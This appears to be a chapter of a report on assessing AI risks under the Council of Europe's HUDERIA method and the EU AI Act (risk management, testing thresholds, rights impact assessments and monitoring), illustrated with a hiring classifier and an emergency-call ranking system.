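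If the agency can't avoid the harm completely, it should **mitigate** it, in the narrow sense of minimising it. For example, staff could read a random sample of low-ranked applications each week to look for qualified people. This would catch some mistakes but leave a residual risk for applicants outside the sample.

The last two options apply once somebody has suffered harm. The agency could **restore** a wrongly rejected applicant to a position like the one they would have had by offering them the next suitable contract. If that isn't possible, it could **compensate** them for lost income. An agency may need several of these options at once, for instance to help people already harmed and fix the classifier before the next round. It shouldn't treat compensation as a cheaper alternative to prevention.

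The plan also names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, explains how applicants can seek a remedy. Applicants need clear information to do this, since few will challenge a ranking they don't know about. Finally, the agency can return to the zero questions. If reading every application removes most of the time saving, the agency may have little reason to buy the classifier.

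### Events that reopen the assessment

HUDERIA has no fixed timetable for review and leaves the triggers to the organisation. The agency should plan to monitor the system until it retires it, and review more often when conditions change quickly. In this case, several kinds of event should reopen the assessment:

- The supplier retrains the classifier or connects it to a new source of data.
- The agency changes how it records completed contracts, so old and new data no longer mean the same thing.
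- A factory closes, and thousands of people with a different work history apply.
- Parliament changes discrimination law.
- Someone finds a security flaw, or a complaint reveals that the system has harmed applicants.
- Managers start to use the scores for another purpose, such as choosing people for training.

The factory closure is the easiest to miss because the software hasn't changed. To catch it, the agency could set a numerical trigger for a review in advance, such as a gap of more than five percentage points between two groups' selection rates.

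### The formula in the original proposal

Leslie and colleagues proposed a *risk index number* for the first stage of the analysis, where it helped to decide how much further work and consultation a project needed. The formula is:

**risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

Gravity, meaning scale, runs from 1 (moderate or minor) to 4 (catastrophic), and assessors assume the worst case. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

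The formula adds the scores because the categories are treated as roughly logarithmic. If each step on a scale represents about ten times as much as the step before, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

The count includes everyone the system affects over time, so five years of use at the employment agency would mean up to 50,000 applicants and a score of 1. The first estimate for career gaps is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The table shows the other scores.

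| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps, first estimate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Career gaps, after the test | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Leak of health details | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| No explanation for applicants | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Moderate |

The change from "possible" to "likely" increases the work the proposal recommends. At a moderate level, the agency could focus on selected risks after consulting experts and stakeholders, but at a high level the proposal recommends full diligence and comprehensive engagement, such as a partnership with the people affected.

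The final method has no formula. Authorities or project teams can choose to use a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or a qualitative judgement. Dropping the formula has advantages. The index ranks a critical and irreversible leak below a failure to explain decisions, partly because it leaves reversibility for the later stage. It also exaggerates small differences, because the moderate band is only half a point wide and moving a harm by one step in gravity or likelihood always takes it out of the band. The proposal itself mistakenly describes a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as high risk, when the score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

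The main loss is that outsiders have less to check. With the index, an auditor could ask why the agency scored likelihood at 2 after a test that pointed to 3, and compare the answer with another agency's. Under the final method, two agencies could buy the same classifier, reach opposite conclusions and both follow the guidance. The final resources also lack the proposal's automatic instructions to stop if a team couldn't establish a legal basis for its system.

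Dropping the formula also didn't remove the problem of rare but severe harms. The proposal considered probability at the first stage but later used severity to decide which harms to tackle first, in line with UN guidance, so the agency would have tackled the leak before the missing explanations. The final method bases priorities on both probability and severity, so the agency could defend tackling the missing explanations first.

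Other designs use numerical scores but limit what each score covers. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) proposes a separate index for each right and judging severity partly against case law. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire for its own systems. A country that adopts HUDERIA could also add a simple rule that auditors can check, such as requiring a full assessment for any critical harm.

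### Unfinished parts and official status

According to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the AI committee planned to complete the supporting model in 2025. In November of that year, however, it adopted only the COBRA resources. Another committee, CDNET, took over the guidance on roles and responsibilities, along with the resources on stakeholder engagement, and was due to adopt both in 2026. These materials are meant to include questions for identifying stakeholders and examples of ways to consult stakeholders. Without them, an agency has to rely on the general text or go back to the Turing Institute's proposal.

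The lists also skip from C to E. The AI committee considered a Resource D and left it out, without ruling out adding it later. The publication doesn't describe what Resource D would contain.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that experts met in Strasbourg in February 2026 to discuss an online tool, a study of what companies need, and how usable the COBRA resources are. In July, the OECD's *HUDERIA* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, still listed only the COBRA resources as tools in the model, which is weak evidence that the other parts had not yet appeared.

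Official sources also differ on what ministers did with the COBRA resources on 25 February 2026. The publication and the Council of Europe's news item *HUDERIA Model* (2026) both state that the Committee of Ministers "approved" them. But the formal decision, also titled *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them, which normally means acknowledging a document without endorsing its content. The decision is the better evidence, so a government shouldn't cite the resources as ministerial policy. The difference has no legal effect because HUDERIA is voluntary.

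### A first trial

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of HUDERIA on a Korean tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The human rights group had little time and few experts, so it used ChatGPT to draft answers to the COBRA questions. The drafts contained errors and generalities that needed substantial correction, and they were harder to review because nobody in the group could explain where the answers came from. Still, the structured questions helped the group identify issues that earlier discussions had missed, and the group found them a useful complement to its more open conversations.

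The pilot is encouraging but limited evidence. The team assessed the tool at an early design stage, so the pilot couldn't show whether the method prevents harm in use. One author works on AI for the Council of Europe. The group also used unpublished resources with help from a chatbot, so its experience may not match that of an agency whose staff answer the questions themselves.

The same shortcut will probably tempt other organisations. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports a small pilot in which leading language models regularly did poorly at identifying the human rights issues in a case. A mistake at that point affects every later step. If a chatbot failed to connect career gaps with sex discrimination, the employment agency might never run the test that revealed the problem. The study also criticises HUDERIA for giving no empirical way to tell whether a model used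 in an assessment can reason about rights.

Human assessors find the work difficult too. Privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) were particularly concerned about the difficulty of measuring human rights risks. One who had already carried out a rights assessment said "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for guidance from EU and national authorities.

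## The EU AI Act before release: risk management and testing

Unlike HUDERIA, which is voluntary, Article 9 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of *high-risk AI systems* to manage risk. Before release, a provider must identify its system's risks, reduce them, test the system and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must then continue this process throughout the system's life. The Act became law in 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed Article 9 until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

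### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. It can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, as summarised in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

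Suppose a software firm sells a system that listens to calls to an ambulance service and ranks them by urgency. The system is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. The hiring classifier from the HUDERIA example would also be high-risk, because the annex's employment entry covers tools that filter job applications.

A system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that files emergency recordings by date would probably qualify, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. The provider makes this judgement first, and if it wrongly decides that a system is exempt, nobody carries out the Article 9 work. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on classification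 cover the thresholds and the role of human oversight, among other things.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the product route in July 2026. It amended the definition of a safety component. Software that only shortens waiting times for a lift, unlike software that detects a hand in the closing door, has no safety function and will normally fall outside the definition unless its failure could endanger someone. The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products that must meet the full high-risk rules directly. Further legislation will set the AI rules for machinery.

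### Article 9, step by step

*Article 9*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The text describes risk management as a continuous process that the provider must document, review and update.

The provider starts by **identifying** the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. For the emergency system, these might include ranking a cardiac arrest as routine, giving worse rankings to callers with strong accents, and leaking recordings that contain health details. Unknown risks count only if they are reasonably foreseeable, so a provider doesn't have to predict something like the pandemic that changed the Epic sepsis model's alerts.

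Next, the provider **estimates and evaluates** the risks under the intended use and under *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. For example, dispatchers on an understaffed night shift may start ignoring the calls at the bottom of the list, even if the instructions require them to listen to every call.

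The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether providers must act on risks from misuse. Paragraph 2 requires measures against the risks identified in its first step, which mentions only the system's intended purpose. But paragraph 5 requires providers to reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which includes misuse. Paragraph 5 is the better guide, since there would be little reason to evaluate misuse and then do nothing about it.

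The provider must also **evaluate any other risks that appear in monitoring data** collected after release. No such data exist before a first release, though a provider may have some from an earlier version.

The provider then **adopts measures** in a set order:

1. It eliminates or reduces the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The firm could train the system on more calls from noisy lines.
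2. Where appropriate, it adds controls for risks it can't eliminate. For example, the software could send every uncertain case straight to a dispatcher.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. It could tell the ambulance service how often the system misses urgent calls from children.

A provider therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual if it could have fixed the design. HUDERIA ranks measures in a similar order, but then adds restoring and compensating the people harmed, which Article 9 doesn't cover. When choosing measures, the provider must also consider what deployers are likely to know. A warning about confidence scores may be of little use to a dispatcher who has never seen such a score.

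Finally, the **residual risk must be judged acceptable**, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgement matters because several risks can each seem acceptable alone but be unacceptable together. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

High-risk systems must also meet other requirements on data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), which analyses the Commission's original draft, describes Article 9 as a backup for the risks that remain after a provider has met these requirements. The final text also requires providers to consider how the requirements interact. For instance, longer call logs help investigators understand a missed emergency, but they require the service to store more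 health data.

### Risks outside the provider's control

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If a region has too few ambulances, some urgent callers will wait too long however well the software ranks them, and the software firm doesn't have to solve that problem. The limit is sensible because providers don't run the control room, and the Act gives deployers their own duties.

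The limit is harder to defend for a serious flaw that nobody can reasonably fix. On a literal reading, Article 9 doesn't cover such a flaw, so the flaw doesn't count towards the residual risk that must be acceptable. A provider could then release a dangerous system because its worst flaw can't be fixed. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this. The reference to technical information probably brings most such risks back within Article 9's scope, because a provider can nearly always tell deployers about a flaw, and deployers can then limit how they use the system. If the system is still too dangerous, the provider would have to conclude that the residual risk is unacceptable and not release it.

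### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Providers must test a high-risk system to find the best measures against its risks, to make sure it performs consistently for its intended purpose, and to check that it meets the Act's other requirements. They must test before release and, as appropriate, during development. Tests may take place in real-world conditions, under the rules in Article 60.

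The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 9 gives no numbers and doesn't define "probabilistic". One sensible interpretation is that thresholds should allow for chance in test results.

For the emergency system, an obvious metric is the *miss rate*, the proportion of truly urgent calls that the system ranks as non-urgent. Suppose the firm tests 300 urgent calls and the system misses none. That doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, and the calls are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no misses is:

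**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

If the system really missed 1% of urgent calls, the chance of seeing no misses in the test would be 4.9%, and it would be lower still if the true rate were higher. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The *rule of three* is a useful shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

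| Urgent calls tested | Calls missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The form of the threshold matters, as the row with three misses shows. If the firm's target were "no more than 1% missed in the test", three misses in 300 would pass, even though the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. The same result would not meet a threshold of "95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%".

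A small test can also fail a good system. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would handle 300 urgent calls without a miss only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows for a few misses is fairer to the provider. With 473 urgent calls, for example, one miss still supports a rate below 1%.

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to keep testing until the result looks good. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no misses in a sample of 300. If the firm tested ten fresh samples and reported only the best, it would have about a 40% chance of reporting a result with no misses.

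The firm needs a second metric, because a system that ranked every call as urgent would never miss an urgent one. The firm could cap the share of non-urgent calls ranked as urgent, since too many false alarms would make the ranking useless.

### What the 300 calls must be like

The calculation assumes, among other things, that all 300 test calls are urgent. If only one call in ten is urgent, a sample of 300 ordinary calls contains about 30 urgent ones, and finding no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

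The calls must be a random sample of the urgent calls the system will receive. If the firm leaves out recordings with poor sound, the result won't apply to callers on bad lines. The calls should also be independent of each other, because ten reports of the same motorway crash are closer to one case than to ten. The firm must also keep the test calls out of the training data, or the system may do well on them because it was trained on them.

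Somebody has to decide which calls were really urgent. If the firm uses the dispatchers' original decisions, it will never find the emergencies that both the system and the dispatchers missed. Hospital records would be better evidence, though they take longer to collect. The test result holds only while the callers, phone lines and software stay roughly the same.

An overall result can also hide a problem in one group. If 30 of the 300 callers spoke English as a second language, a test with no misses still leaves a possible miss rate of up to 9.5% for that group. Checking results by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data, which the Act allows providers to process for this purpose under strict conditions. The Omnibus lets providers use this permission before the high-risk rules apply, and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems.

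### Consistent performance

A test that runs each call once measures the average miss rate, but it doesn't show whether the system would rank the same call the same way twice, or whether slightly different wording from the caller would change the result.

These differences can be large even for the best general-purpose models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. Each model tried every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

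Small differences in single-try accuracy became much larger on the stricter measure, consistent accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single-try accuracy and 29.4 points behind on consistent accuracy. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistent accuracy came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

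Some of the drop comes from requiring many correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors fell repeatedly on the same few questions. Errors like that would be especially worrying in an emergency system, because the overall miss rate could be low while the same kind of caller was repeatedly misranked.

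The firm could therefore run each test call several times and make variants with different accents, wording and background noise. But it shouldn't count the repeats as extra cases, because thirty urgent calls run ten times each provide much less evidence about the overall miss rate than 300 separate calls.

The size of the gap won't carry over directly to emergency calls. Kelly and colleagues used text and image questions, and chose them partly because some models had got them wrong. Article 9 doesn't define "consistently", so a provider has to decide whether to measure consistency across repeated runs, groups of callers, or both.

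### How much risk is acceptable?

If the ambulance service receives 50,000 urgent calls a year, a miss rate of 1% would mean 500 missed emergencies. It is unclear whether the Act would treat that risk as "acceptable", because it doesn't define the term, and lawyers disagree about how far providers must go to reduce a risk.

Under the strictest reading, a provider would have to make any design change that works, whatever the cost, because the phrase "as far as technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. A more lenient reading borrows a principle from British safety law, that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Under ALARP, a provider must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A third approach is ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which requires a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Schuett notes that Fraser and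 Bello y Villarino advocated a cost–benefit approach to the draft Act.

The three can give different answers, as these invented figures for two design changes show.

| Cost of the change | Value of the harm it prevents | Technically feasible | ALARP | Cost–benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | €2 million | Required | Required | Not required |
| €200 million | €2 million | Required | Not required | Not required |

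The drafting history partly supports each side. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final version replaced this phrase with "technically feasible", which suggests that lawmakers wanted a less absolute duty. But the new wording doesn't mention cost either, and lawmakers rejected the European Parliament's proposal to add an explicit reasonableness test for judging residual risk.

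Supporters of the lenient readings point out that Article 9 covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce, that it requires "appropriate" measures, and that the Act also aims to support innovation. They add that the strict reading sets no limit on what a firm must do, because a firm can always collect more training data. Supporters of the strict reading reply that cost–benefit analysis requires somebody to put a price on a missed cardiac arrest, and that the provider has an interest in choosing a low one.

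ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") probably fits the text best. Pure cost–benefit analysis would leave the words "technically feasible" with almost no effect, while an unlimited duty is hard to reconcile with "reasonably" in paragraph 3. No court can decide which reading is correct until the duty applies, so a cautious provider should be ready to explain why it rejected any design change that would have worked.

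EU law on medical devices expressly allows manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits, but Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't mention benefits. This omission is a good argument against allowing useful systems a higher residual risk. Still, some comparison with current practice seems unavoidable. If dispatchers working alone miss 3% of urgent calls, a system that reduces the figure to 1% is hard to call unacceptable, provided it doesn't miss more calls from any one group.

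### Can a provider judge risks to people's rights?

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment; in practice, the provider does. For most Annex III uses, including emergency calls, the provider also checks its own compliance with the Act, with no outside assessor.

Self-assessment is familiar from product safety, but it is harder to defend for fundamental rights. Suppose the emergency system misses 1% of urgent calls overall, but 6% of those from the tenth of callers who have strong accents and about 0.4% of those from everyone else. The firm might consider the average acceptable, even though callers with strong accents would bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. There are also many measures of fairness, which often conflict, so the firm could choose whichever makes its system look best.

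The main argument for letting providers judge which risks are acceptable is that somebody has to decide before release, and the provider knows the most about the system. The provider's decision also isn't final, because regulators can examine the records, and calling unlawful discrimination an acceptable risk doesn't make it lawful. This argument is reasonable as long as regulators do check. Otherwise, the people most at risk would have to find out for themselves that the system was treating them worse, and a caller whose ambulance came late, for example, is unlikely to know why.

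A court reviewing a provider's decision after a death might be too harsh on a provider that made the decision carefully, because people tend to overestimate how predictable the death was. One proposed solution is for courts to examine how the provider reached its decision, much as they do with company directors, and to give less weight to the outcome. This would protect careful providers, but it could also protect one that followed every step and still accepted a risk that few outsiders would accept.

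### The draft standard, prEN 18228

Technical standards are meant to turn these general duties into practical methods. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them for the AI Act at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The standard for Article 9 is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228. It applies product-safety methods to AI and has much in common with ISO 14971, the medical device standard. Its main parts include:

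- **Risk acceptability criteria.** Management sets a policy for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The provider then establishes criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
- **A test plan.** This written document describes the aims of the tests, how the provider will carry them out and when.
- **A risk management file.** The file holds the test plan and the other records that the process produces, so that somebody can later check what the provider knew and decided.

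Like ISO 14971, the draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so one firm could set a maximum miss rate of 1% and another 0.1%. Leaving the levels open is reasonable because no single number would suit emergency calls, exam marking and border control, and a technical committee has little authority to decide how many missed emergencies society should accept. But it means the standard won't settle the dispute over what is "acceptable". An informative annex discusses how to set criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, which suggests that the drafters expect providers to make these judgements.

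The draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, about fifteen months after the due date of February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. National standards bodies comment and vote at this stage. The Finnish consultation closed on 9 July, according to SFS (2026), Finland's standards body, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the closing date in Germany.

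iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC may be able to keep to it by skipping the final formal vote, an exceptional step described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

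A negative vote would mean more work, as it did for EN 18286, the standard on quality management. That draft failed its first enquiry and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version in July 2026, and it became the first published standard in support of the Act. The EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. The standard helps providers organise their work but does not replace a standard on assessing risk.

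### Why the EU delayed the rules

Most of the high-risk rules in Annex III areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

The European Union gives two main reasons in the regulation's preamble. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so Article 9 will apply even if prEN 18228 isn't ready.

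The Act already let small and medium-sized enterprises use simplified technical documentation and a proportionate quality management system, and it limited their fines. The Omnibus extends several of these measures to *small mid-caps*, companies above the usual limit of 250 employees but with fewer than 750. None of this lowers the standard for residual risk, so a firm with 20 employees still has to show that its emergency system is acceptably safe. White & Case likewise concludes that the simplified route leaves many substantive requirements in place.

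The best argument for the delay is that without it, providers would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and perhaps redo their work once the standards appeared. A manufacturer that needed an outside assessment might not have found anyone authorised to carry it out. Fixed dates also make planning easier than a deadline that depends on a committee's progress.

The argument against the delay is that people affected by these systems have to wait longer for protection. For sixteen months, an ambulance service can buy a new ranking system whose provider has no duty under Article 9 to test it, although the preamble states that the changes don't reduce the level of protection. The delay also disadvantages firms that prepared on time and gives others longer to release systems before the rules begin. The Act generally covers systems released before then only if their design later changes significantly,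 although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

Providers could begin before the European standard was ready. Schuett suggested in 2023 that they could use the NIST framework or an international standard as a rough guide, though following either would not give them the presumption of compliance. The case for delay is therefore stronger for products that need an outside assessor than for Annex III systems that providers can assess themselves, but Annex III systems received the longer extension.

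Providers may also have less extra time than it seems. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If prEN 18228 comes out on schedule in March 2027 and takes as long to be cited, providers of Annex III systems will have roughly five months to use it before the duty applies.

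## The EU AI Act in use: rights assessments, monitoring and modification

A provider can test a high-risk system thoroughly and still know little about the people a particular deployer will use it on. The EU AI Act therefore adds duties that apply once the system is in use. Some deployers must assess how the system could affect people's rights. Providers must monitor it and report serious incidents, and a large enough change to it requires a new assessment. For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties take effect in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will work.

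### Which deployers must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use an Annex III system. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as a private hospital. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

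The ambulance service that buys the call-ranking software and the regional employment agency that uses the hiring classifier would both have to make an assessment. A supermarket chain could use the same classifier without one, even though a wrongly rejected applicant loses income in both cases. The best argument for treating public bodies and the chain differently is that people can rarely choose another ambulance service or benefits office, while a job applicant can try another shop. The argument is weaker if most shops buy the same tool. The chain would still have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the classifier and tell applicants that it uses it.

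### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. The ambulance service would have to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system, from the incoming call to the dispatch of an ambulance
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the kinds of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the provider's instructions
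5. how staff will oversee the system
6. what the service will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

The deployer's own work matters because its callers may differ from those in the provider's tests. Suppose again that one in ten callers has a strong accent, and that the software misses 6% of urgent calls from these callers and 1% of urgent calls overall. In a city where three in ten callers have strong accents, the same software would miss about 2.1% of urgent calls.

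The list omits some important questions. The service doesn't have to explain why it needs the system or whether a simpler method would do, although HUDERIA includes both questions at the start. Human oversight is the only preventive measure the list names, because the sixth element covers measures for when a risk has already turned into harm. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the service must abandon its plan, although discrimination or data protection law might stop it.

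### Updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work when a service installs the same software in a second control room, but the earlier assessment could miss differences between the two groups of callers. The Act sets no timetable for review. The deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed, so a deployer that doesn't look for changes may never find a reason to update it.

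*Article 27* also requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, by sending it a completed official template. The deployer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The authority may exempt a deployer only in the rare cases where it has allowed a system into use early for urgent reasons, such as public security. Public authorities must also register their use of a system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment. The public can't see the entries on policing, migration and border control.

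Enforcement of Article 27 may vary between EU countries because each can set its own penalty. The Act lists the breaches for which a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and a breach of Article 27 isn't on the list.

### Comparison with the data protection impact assessment

Emergency calls contain health details, so the ambulance service will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment as well.

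| | Data protection assessment (GDPR) | Rights assessment (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| Trigger | Processing likely to pose a high risk to people | First use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| Must it justify the need? | Yes | No |
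| Views of the people affected | The organisation must seek them where appropriate | No duty to seek them |
| Regulator's role | Advises before the start if the risk would stay high | Receives the results in every case |

The law firm activeMind.legal concluded before the Omnibus that the two assessments overlap but neither replaces the other. That is still true, but the Omnibus made them easier to combine by letting a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. The combined document may still be long. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, is 64 pages.

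The GDPR gives the regulator a better chance to prevent harm than the AI Act does, because it can advise before a high-risk project starts. Under the AI Act, the authority learns about every assessment but may receive hundreds at once, and the deployer can start using the system in the meantime.

Neither law requires consultation in every case. The AI Act's preamble suggests that deployers "could" involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring larger deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final text does not include this requirement. The GDPR may therefore require an ambulance service to seek callers' views, even though the AI Act leaves the choice to the service. Deployers who want to consult could also use the methods that Leslie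 and colleagues compared for HUDERIA. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which offers EU-funded researchers advice that has no official status, also discusses participation.

### The draft template and the Catalan model

The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The EU's AI Office wrote it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and opened it for comment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template turns the elements of Article 27 into questions, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must make the assessment and when. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December 2026 for volunteers, so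 the trial has no results yet. Deployers will have to use the final template, and the Commission plans an online version.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has more experience. It presented its own model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, after a working group had tried it on four real cases. Alessandro Mantelero, who wrote *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, led the group. According to his university, the cases showed that assessors could avoid long checklists (reported in Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Later in 2025, an APDCAT official said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference.

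In October 2026 APDCAT released free software based on the model. The user describes the system, chooses the rights it may affect and gives each right four risk ratings. After the user enters mitigations, the program recalculates the residual risk and produces a report. It runs entirely on the user's computer. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, which is the main weakness of any such tool. For example, an ambulance service that had never thought about accents could get a low risk score for discrimination.

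The four cases are useful evidence that organisations can complete a rights assessment without a very long form. But this finding comes from the people who designed the method, and it concerns how easy the method is to use. Nobody has yet compared how people fare when a deployer makes an assessment and when it doesn't.

### Records

An investigator who asks why the software ranked a heart attack as routine will need its *technical documentation* and its *logs*. The documentation shows how the provider designed, trained and tested the system, how it managed the risks, and which later changes it planned. The logs, which automatically record events while the system runs, must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use.

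| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | 6 months, unless another law provides otherwise |
| Rights assessment | Deployer | Article 27 sets none |

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. A family might learn only a year later that software had ranked their call, and by then the service could have deleted the log. The Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so an ambulance service should probably keep logs for at least as long as people can bring a claim. But under data protection law, an organisation shouldn't keep personal data longer than it needs to.

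### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. The provider must write a monitoring plan proportionate to the risks and use the findings to check that the system still complies with the Act. The findings also feed into the risk assessment under Article 9.

The provider depends on deployers for much of the data. The call-ranking software can record that it ranked a call low, but only hospital records show that the caller was having a heart attack. Deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions and pass on relevant information to the provider. The Act doesn't specify which data they must share or how often, so a sensible provider would settle this in the contract.

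The Commission was originally going to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union explains in the preamble that this lets providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. But regulators will find it harder to compare providers' plans. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the guidance and the start of the duty.

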